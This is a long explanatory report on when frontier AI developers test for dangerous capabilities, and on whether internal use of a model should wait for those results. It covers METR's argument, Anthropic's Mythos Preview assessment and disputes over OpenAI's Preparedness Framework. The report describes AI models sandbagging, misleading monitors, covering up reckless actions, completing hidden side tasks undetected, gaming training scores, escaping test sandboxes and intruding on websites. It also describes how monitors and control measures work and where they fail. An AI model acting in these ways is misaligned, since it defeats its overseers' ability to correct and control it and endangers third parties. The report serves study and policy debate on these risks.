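# When AI developers test for dangerous capabilities: before internal use or before release

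## What is tested, and what counts as internal use?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test whether those models could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or running a major cyberattack. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Many developers also publish a safety policy that sets out which severe risks they test for and what they will do at each level of capability. They tied many of the duties in these policies to external release, the point at which anyone outside the company gets access to a model.

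A company's own staff usually get a model before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. That model is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Other models stay internal for longer, or are never released. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

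METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework and committed to run evaluations before, during and after training. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Early testing was therefore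 part of the idea almost from the beginning, but the Seoul clause does not separately mention the point when a company's own staff start using the model.

### A model's life, from pretraining to release

In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network vast amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The run can take months, and engineers save versions along the way, called checkpoints, which can already be tested. Microsoft's policy provides for a quick screening test during pretraining, another when pretraining ends and another before deployment. A raw checkpoint is hard to test well, though, because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions that a benchmark (a standard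 set of test problems) may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

The next phase, called later training or post-training, includes fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems. In this phase, the model gains much of its skill at long practical tasks and learns to refuse harmful requests. Developers often also make a helpful-only version, which complies with requests without the usual refusals, for testing and research. Tests on checkpoints from this phase are more informative than tests on raw checkpoints, but the model will still change afterward.

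Once a near-final candidate model exists, evaluators can test it in isolation, on machines with no connection to the company's systems or the internet. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that closer study of a model near a worrying level of ability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. A developer that wants results before any employee relies on the model has to get them at this stage or earlier.

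Limited staff trials come next, in which a small group tries the model and reports faults. Wide internal use follows, when most of the company and its automated systems can use the model. A developer can divide this period into finer stages. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on future models. Amodei also said that the company had delayed the "full internal deployment" of one model, which implies that internal deployment can also be partial. After internal use, the developer gives selected partners access and then, for most models, releases the model to the public. Testing can continue at each of these stages and resume whenever the developer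 updates the model.

Developers do not always follow this sequence. Where early results suggest little risk, some start limited deployments while their in-house tests are still running. An internal model may also have no settled version to test. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that without customers who expect stable versions, a company can continually fine-tune a model and connect it to other systems. Delaney and colleagues propose reassessing such a model if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, whether because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained with a novel method that makes hidden bad aims harder to rule out. Fixing a bug or adding one tool would not be enough on its own to require reassessment, although they accept that many small changes can add up to a riskier system.

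### What an evaluation measures

To take a harmless example, suppose a developer wanted to know whether a new model could teach a beginner to tune a piano. The easiest approach is to give the model a quiz on piano tuning and compare its score with that of an older model that nobody managed to learn from. If the new model does worse, the developer can reasonably stop testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this comparison a relative capability assessment.

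If the new model does better, the evaluators might ask professional tuners where beginners get stuck. Beginners might, for example, struggle to hear the slow beat between two strings that are slightly out of tune. In a bottleneck assessment, the evaluators check whether the model can coach someone past that one obstacle. The most expensive option is to recruit forty beginners, give half of them the model and the other half only an ordinary web search, and have them all try to tune a piano. If 12 of the 20 with the model succeed (60%), against 5 of the 20 without it (25%), the model's "uplift" is 35 percentage points, though with groups this small a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points to about 64. A threat simulation is the same exercise with piano tuning replaced by safe stand-ins for the steps of a biological attack. The developer compares the results with a capability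 threshold, a level of ability at which its safety policy requires further safeguards.

Passing such a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows only that it did not do it with the prompts, tools and computing time it was given. The piano model may have failed only because it had no microphone. Better instructions, software that lets a model search the web or run code, or a little more fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the first attempt missed. Refusals can hide an ability completely, which is why evaluators like to use helpful-only models. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted by METR). A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

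Further training also widens the gap between the model that was tested and the one staff use. If a developer tests a checkpoint in March and then runs two months of reinforcement learning, a reassuring result is weak evidence about the model staff receive in May. Tools and prompting methods keep improving even when the weights are frozen, so Microsoft's policy provides for repeating the screening at least every six months.

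An uplift study can understate what a model is able to do and still overstate how much damage would follow, because the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal. A real attacker would have to find all of these alone, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

Developers also test alignment and safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as refusal training, monitoring or limits on access. For a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, a capability evaluation checks whether it can break into a practice network when told to. An alignment assessment examines what the model tends to do, for instance whether it breaks into a server that nobody mentioned because the server was in the way of its task. In a safeguard test, people try to trick the protected model into attacking a network for them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),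 Anthropic plans alignment assessments and attacks on its own safeguards as separate pieces of work. In its first framework, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on versions with and without safeguards to see what difference the safeguards made.

A developer cannot run all these tests at the same time. It can measure capability on a checkpoint that has no protections, but it can test a filter only after building it, and an alignment assessment is most informative when run on the version people will use. A good result for the public version's safeguards also does not apply to staff who work with a helpful-only model.

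### Hard cases of internal use

Internal use, which many writers call internal deployment, means use of a model by the developer's own staff or automated systems for real work. Testing a model in isolation does not count. Published definitions differ on when internal use begins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively for the developing organisation, so a system counts even if no one has used it yet. Kwon and Casper require that the system already be performing tasks and generating value inside the company.

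An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write the company's code is using the model internally under either definition. If the engineer uses the same version as customers, with the same protections, Delaney and colleagues would not count this as internal use. They would count it if the staff version had stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

Suppose an agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, designs experiments, edits code and launches training runs on its own overnight. The work is real, and Stix and colleagues include AI systems among the possible users of an internal model, conceivably as the only users. Classifying the run is harder when it began as a test. A researcher might give the agent a real engineering problem to see how good it is, like the answer and merge the code. By the real-work definition, this was testing up to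 the merge and internal use afterwards, although the model did not change. Kwon and Casper find the same unclear boundary between research and operational use in laws that exempt research.

A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, is testing the model rather than using it, provided the environment is sealed. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* says that since July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test took actions their developers had not planned or had forbidden, and that some of the models got onto the internet and intruded on websites. The consequences had been minor as of late November. Developers have to check that an environment is isolated rather than assume so because it is called a sandbox.

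Contractors who rate a model's answers are harder to classify as internal or external users. Their ratings feed into training, which suggests development, but they may work for an outside vendor and be free to ask the model anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 raters, vetted by vendors and not by Anthropic, generated around 133 million exchanges on feedback platforms where, until April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both logging and the blocking of dangerous requests. Most of the raters could hold open-ended conversations, so in terms of risk this looks much more like outside access than staff use.

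Giving a model to an early-access partner is an external release, however few partners there are, because the partner is outside the company. Mythos Preview had an external release in this sense in April 2026, when it went to a small set of cybersecurity partners with no plan for general sale. *Deployment Guidance*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, instead puts internal personnel and a limited number of outside testers in one category, separate from the public. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as exclusive to the developer, but they list early-access and red-teaming programmes among the groups that might have privileged access.

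Developers' policies differ on which internal uses they cover. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents deployed only internally if they represent a substantial advance in capability. Anthropic commits to covering certain internal models in its risk reports, which periodically assess the severe risks from its models and safeguards together. At a minimum, these are the models it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", so use as an engineer's coding assistant does not meet that minimum by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on a review before internal deployment. The version of Google DeepMind's policy in METR's December 2025 comparison spread parts of the risk assessment across development but tied a definite commitment to a model's first external deployment.

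A release gate requires testing or safeguards to be complete before external release. An internal-use gate sets the same kind of requirement before staff use a model for real work. A developer can have either gate or both. It can also let staff start using a model and have to produce only a written account some weeks later. For each policy and law, we therefore need to establish which duties apply at which point: at a checkpoint, before the first employee relies on the model, before an agent runs unattended, before the first outsider gets access, or only at public launch.

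## Why does it matter whether testing comes before internal use?

When a company waits until shortly before release to test a model, its staff may already have relied on it for months. The best-known objection to this timing is METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. At the time, outside evaluators, including METR, also focused on testing before public release.

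### METR's argument

METR compares AI with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them, because the main risk is to the person who buys or uses the product. METR accepts that testing before release would also suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

A powerful model can harm outsiders while only its developer has access to it, and METR describes three ways this could happen. Someone may steal the model's weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model. An employee may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model, working as an agent, may pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights off the company's hardware, or winning human supporters through persuasion or coercion.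 METR adds that this last danger can arise even during training. People who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must already take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results, and METR wants the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons.

METR argues that testing after internal use has begun therefore cannot prevent harm from that use. Strictly, this is true only of harm that occurs before the results arrive. A company that tests in the sixth week of internal use can still guard against harm in the seventh. But if the release date determines the test date, the company may have no results for the whole internal phase, which can continue indefinitely if it never releases the model.

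METR also compares how easily a company can undo each step. It says that withdrawing a model from customers, or telling staff to stop using it, ends the risk from that use. But halting a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because someone can still steal the weights that already exist.

The contrast is overstated for internal use, because code that a model wrote and data that it generated stay in the company's systems after staff stop using it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, examines six ways a model inside the company could cause serious harm. Two of them would outlast the model's withdrawal: hidden weaknesses in code that later models could exploit, and poisoned training data for those models. If sabotage of this kind is possible, the case for testing before internal use is stronger than METR argued.

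At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use, which leaves room for a limited staff trial first. Beyond that, it wants them to forecast a model's abilities before training and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. It also recommends better monitoring of internal use, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more disclosure about unreleased models, though it concedes that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

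METR considers testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction. But it objects to treating a model as completely safe until release.

### What an early test would change

Early testing helps least against theft. A thief can copy the weights whether or not staff have started using the model, and testing doesn't make them harder to copy. A test result helps only if the company has decided beforehand what security each result would require, and holds back further training or wider access until that security is in place. Even then, the weights have only the old protection while the test runs. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models. This can take a lot of work. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least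 six weeks in late 2026, and the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

An early test is more useful against misuse by staff. If evaluators find that a helpful-only version gives real help with a cyberattack, the company can restrict that version to a few people and log what they ask before anyone else gets access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious insider might otherwise strip out a model's safety filters and direct it to carry out a massive attack, or use it to pass its own weights to a foreign government. By the time of a release test, such a person could have had access for months. METR also doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret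 how to use an extremely powerful system. Capability tests can't address that concern, because a company can pass all of them and still make its decisions this way.

Timing matters most when the model could itself cause harm. In assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether it would succeed despite monitoring and security. Alignment assessments help answer the first question. To test the second, Anthropic gave the model an ordinary task along with a secret side task and checked whether it could complete the side task undetected. Unlike any earlier model, Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded even while writing out long chains of reasoning, though its success rate remained low.

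A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally can use the results to decide how far to trust its monitors and how much to let the model do unattended. Those decisions directly affect the risk. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely from models that cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and whose work people review closely. It is more concerned about models that routinely run large technical projects with little human oversight.

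If the company tests only after its agents have been writing code for two months, a bad result means it also has to review all that code. Transformer's example is a model that alters a few numbers, hides an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards a dead end. Such acts are hard to catch in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### The case for testing later, or in stages

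An early version of a model may behave differently from the finished one. During the development of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently try to cover them up. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions, trained before Anthropic introduced some of its most effective corrections. Testing those versions would have made the final model look worse than it was, and evaluators would have had to repeat the work. But Anthropic's staff were using those versions extensively, and some outside pilot users also had access to them. The early versions were therefore the right ones to test to find out whether internal use was safe.

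A company also knows its staff and can vet, monitor and dismiss them, which gives it more control over them than over anonymous customers. This lowers the chance that any one user is malicious, but employees may have helpful-only versions of a model, and one malicious employee could be enough to cause serious harm. Knowing the staff also doesn't protect against a model that acts on its own. According to Transformer, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, and OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to AI-written internal code a hundredfold in six months. When a few employees can each leave many agents running, the number of employees is a poor measure of exposure.

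Waiting for test results can slow safety research along with everything else. OpenAI temporarily withdrew an unreleased model from its staff in 2026 after the model misbehaved. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon saw this as a good sign for safety, but acknowledged that it came "at expense to internal acceleration", Transformer reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a way to reduce the delay to safety research. Under the law he wants, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, but could use it for safety work straight away, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

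That exemption would avoid delaying safety research, but a badly behaved model could do great damage there. The first two dangers on Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview are that a model might quietly underperform across safety research or undermine particular safety projects. A company would want at least some test results before relying on the model for this work. The wait need not be long, given the Frontier Model Forum's estimates of how much time such tests take.

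Testing can cause harm. Evaluators sometimes tell a helpful-only model to break into computer systems, which ordinary office work does not involve. Most of the 2026 intrusions listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* happened during tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the problem to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers. This risk is a good reason to check that a test environment is sealed and to try weaker checkpoints first, but it does not justify starting with staff use instead, because a model at work needs many of the connections that a test environment should lack.

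The argument that staff trials provide useful evidence is harder to rebut, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Tests for hidden bad aims are also becoming less dependable for other reasons. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that this kind of auditing was "starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026).

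Anthropic's main answer to this problem for Mythos Preview was data from what it calls pilot internal usage, in which employees gave the model real work and the company monitored it. Anthropic describes this data as "inherently immune" to the problem because there was no test for the model to recognise. The company also tried to make its artificial tests more revealing. Its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with the model's awareness of being tested. This made some bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, modestly more common, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In some tests, an automated investigator gave the model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. Anthropic had not measured how much realism these tools added. It also had no direct evidence that suppressing the signals would reliably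 expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed a situation was real.

Staff trials may also miss behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations because, as Anthropic concedes, employees' requests are less varied and less hostile than those of a purpose-built test. In one exercise, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect the problem. Normal use by staff would not have revealed it either, although a new tool or a new way of running the model might have.

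"Immune" is also a little too strong. Even when an employee's task is real, the model can have reason to think the company is watching. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle decide it cannot risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, but judges this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview.

### Would a small monitored trial satisfy both sides?

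METR's minimum and Anthropic's use of staff trials are compatible. A developer could test a near-final version in isolation, give it to a small group for monitored work, and open it to the rest of the company only after studying the results. The isolated tests would give some idea of how much damage the model could do, so the company could set limits for the trial. The trial would show how the model behaves on real work.

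Even if METR's reasoning is right, the trial is itself internal use, so it cannot prevent harm that happens during it. The company cannot avoid this when gathering evidence about behaviour in real work, because somebody has to be the first to rely on the model. But this does not justify postponing dangerous-capability evaluations, which the company can finish before the trial because they do not require staff to use the model.

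The trial would also have to be small, whereas the early versions of Mythos Preview that caused the severe incidents were already in extensive use. But rare problems may not appear in a small trial. Suppose employees give a model 2,000 tasks and the monitors find nothing wrong. Even if the monitors miss nothing and the tasks are independent and typical of later work, the misbehaviour rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (3 in 2,000), at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million tasks across the company would produce about 1,500 incidents. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have had only an 18% chance of appearing in the trial.

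A larger trial would narrow the uncertainty, but it would also give the model more chances to do harm. It therefore makes sense to expand access in steps and to keep agents away from the most sensitive work, such as training runs and access controls, until the company has observed many more tasks. Much of Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview was offline, meaning it examined the model's actions afterwards. That is enough to learn from a mistake in a draft report, but too late to stop a model from copying data out of the company, so the trial also needs controls that can block an action before it takes effect.

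A trial of this kind would address most of METR's concern about unintended aims and keep the evidence that Anthropic values. It would not protect against theft, and it would stop a malicious employee only if the company also restricted who could use the less protected versions.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

In November 2026, a different proposal gained attention, which was for companies to keep their strongest models for internal use and stop releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, wrote that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. They described models that get around safety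 restrictions to earn a higher score in training, and models that hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. Some people inside and outside the companies supported the proposal for future frontier models, while others questioned whether to train new ones at all.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which outsiders would reach the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical products. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is hard to judge how bad the problems are or how many employees share these fears. But Anthropic itself said in August that its staff were "heavily" using Model 2, an unreleased model it has no plans to sell, for coding, data generation and work by agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

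In reply to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its model releases. OpenAI had also acted on internal use. According to Inc. Russia, the company announced on 18 November that it had temporarily halted the training of some systems, and it introduced a system called Control Room that lets it track the computing jobs its models run and stop dangerous ones.

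Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. METR had made a very similar argument almost two years earlier. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which makes risk assessment the first of five principles for a law on frontier AI. Diario TI reports that he wants companies to assess a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it.

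Keeping a model internal reduces one large risk, because outsiders cannot try thousands of prompts in search of one that gets past its refusals. But METR's three routes to harm all remain possible. If a company's testing duties depend only on release, it never has to test a model it keeps internal, even one it held back because it thought the model was dangerous.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no company use a model to help build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. He argues that if alignment and monitoring are too weak for the public to have a model, they are far too weak for it to do that work. Developers could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Patel expects the gap between internal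 and public models to widen without such a rule, because preparing a model for customers takes effort that a company in a race would rather spend on the next model. A week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had proposed a similar rule that developers use only publicly released models for their internal research.

Patel's argument depends on the claim that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before a model helps build its successor. This is convincing for hidden aims and deception, but less so for misuse. A model might do its research work honestly and still be persuaded by a determined stranger to help with a biological weapon. A company could reasonably let a few vetted researchers use such a model while keeping it from the public. But to justify this, it would need test results showing that susceptibility to misuse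 was the model's only serious problem. The same reasoning would not justify internal use of the models that Mills's sources describe, which mislead the people monitoring them.

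## What must OpenAI do before its staff use a new model?

What OpenAI must do before its staff use a new model depends on what the model is good at, and few conditions apply to some dangerous models. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets out the rules. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

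Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it would create an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen comparable to the deadliest known ones.

### What falls due, and when

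*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, gives OpenAI's general rule. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. The detailed requirements differ by category.

| Category | High: during development | High: before large-scale internal deployment | High: before external deployment | Critical |
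|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls | Nothing further | Misuse safeguards | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Misalignment safeguards | Misuse safeguards | Same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further | Nothing further | Same |

Security controls protect the model's weights and the company's systems from thieves and intruders. Misuse safeguards, such as refusal training and user monitoring, are meant to stop malicious people. Misalignment safeguards, such as limits on internet access and monitors that can block an agent's actions, are meant for a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

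OpenAI's framework requires misuse safeguards only before external deployment. If a model reaches High only in biology, employees whose jobs call for it can therefore use a version that answers any question about pathogens once the security controls are in place. If the model reaches High in cybersecurity instead, OpenAI can let fifty employees try it, but it needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment. The framework doesn't give a number for "large-scale", so OpenAI has to decide whether fifty employees who each run a hundred agents would count.

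OpenAI's lightest requirements apply to self-improvement, the capability most closely tied to internal use. A model reaches High in this category when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The model has that effect through staff use, yet OpenAI requires only security controls at this level. The company treats High as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the larger safety and security investments required at Critical.

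One sign of Critical self-improvement is a superhuman research agent. The other is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. By the time it appeared, staff would have been relying on the model for months.

OpenAI can end the halt at Critical once it has specified suitable safeguards, even if it has not installed them. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An appendix describes safeguards for High models, but there is no equivalent for Critical ones. In section 4.4, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

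### Which models the framework covers

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless the risk is already covered by an existing Safeguards Report, which is OpenAI's internal account of the protections around a model and the danger that remains. The framework's examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally".

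OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. It puts the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders that can recommend safeguards or ask for deeper tests.

For an agent that will never leave the company, "before deployment" can only mean before internal deployment, so the framework does require testing before internal use in that case. The framework is less clear about a model that staff use for three months before customers get it. If the model is also an agent that advances the frontier, the better reading seems to be that giving it to staff is a new deployment in its own right and the tests should come first, because the framework elsewhere uses the term "external deployment" for duties that apply only then. But OpenAI could instead treat it simply as a model planned for external deployment and finish the tests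 just before release. OpenAI doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Another clause can require testing during training. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models indicate that a model could pose a severe risk before external deployment, the company will choose a suitable checkpoint and apply the framework to it. The 2023 beta committed OpenAI to tests during training, but in version 2 they depend on the company's own forecast. OpenAI can therefore skip some uninformative early tests, but if it underestimates the risk, the clause requires no test.

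OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the advisory group. The company's board can reverse that decision.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. The first version had only one sentence on misalignment. He mainly objects that the standard is too vague to be much of a commitment. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not explain how sure it has to be that they do.

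For misalignment, the company can rely on one or more of five claims, including that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, or that monitors would catch misaligned behaviour. Stein-Perlman objects that behavioural tests cannot provide strong evidence of good values, because a misaligned model could undermine its safeguards very rarely, and never during the tests. He also tentatively wishes that High self-improvement capability triggered misalignment safeguards for internal use, which would fill the most obvious gap in the table.

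He is less committed to early testing itself. Delaying a deployment is costly and, in his view, usually unnecessary, so he would rather OpenAI use a safety buffer than rush to finish every test beforehand. OpenAI would estimate how much a model's results might improve with better prompts, tools and tests, add that margin to the current results, and act as soon as the total reached the threshold. A buffer would also let OpenAI test an earlier checkpoint before internal use, if it were large enough to cover gains from the rest of training. Version 2 does not include a buffer.

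### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. It applied this classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was that capable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

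At the High level, the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company replied that the requirement covered only models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown any. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a major cyberattack, without human direction.

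OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

Those words appear in the framework's column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitors could, if it also had long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and contains no such condition.

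OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because the framework describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", which could mean they are required only where the risk exists. Before the dispute began, Stein-Perlman wrote in a footnote that the safeguards might depend on long-range autonomy and that this was "not clear". But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

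The framework's appendix on misalignment supports the critics. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are adequate. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy evaluations. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and the Safety Advisory Group can examine the evidence for it. This claim would have almost no use if the requirement applied only to models with autonomy.

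If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI fell short by its own account. It had begun monitoring its internal models five months earlier, but the monitors examined activity only after it had happened. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

On OpenAI's reading, it had to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of its experts. The other evidence was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But in a separate test by Irregular, a security company, it solved none of the multi-stage attack problems.

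OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each capability. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the safeguards would probably have been required under either reading.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the model was released. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had also broken a California law requiring developers to follow their own policies, but OpenAI denied this. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI over a different matter, under public nuisance and unfair competition law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging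 Face hack*.

By July 2026, the autonomy condition offered OpenAI much less protection. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI had allowed staff limited use of the model, then paused that use after failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The same month, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. They had reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's July 2026 Fortune report on the attack, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now.

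### Astra and the Critical threshold

Several critics thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached Critical. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

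Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, though he accepted that OpenAI could dispute whether the flaws they exploited were severe enough. That argument applies only to the first condition. To show that the models did not meet the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not novel, that the target was not well defended, or that people had given the models more than a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

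On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

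Under a literal reading of OpenAI's rules, a Critical finding would have stopped all further development of Astra until OpenAI had specified suitable protections. OpenAI instead paused only the internal activities that did not meet its newly tightened security requirements. It could argue that being unable to rule out Critical is different from finding it. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its decision in February to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out.

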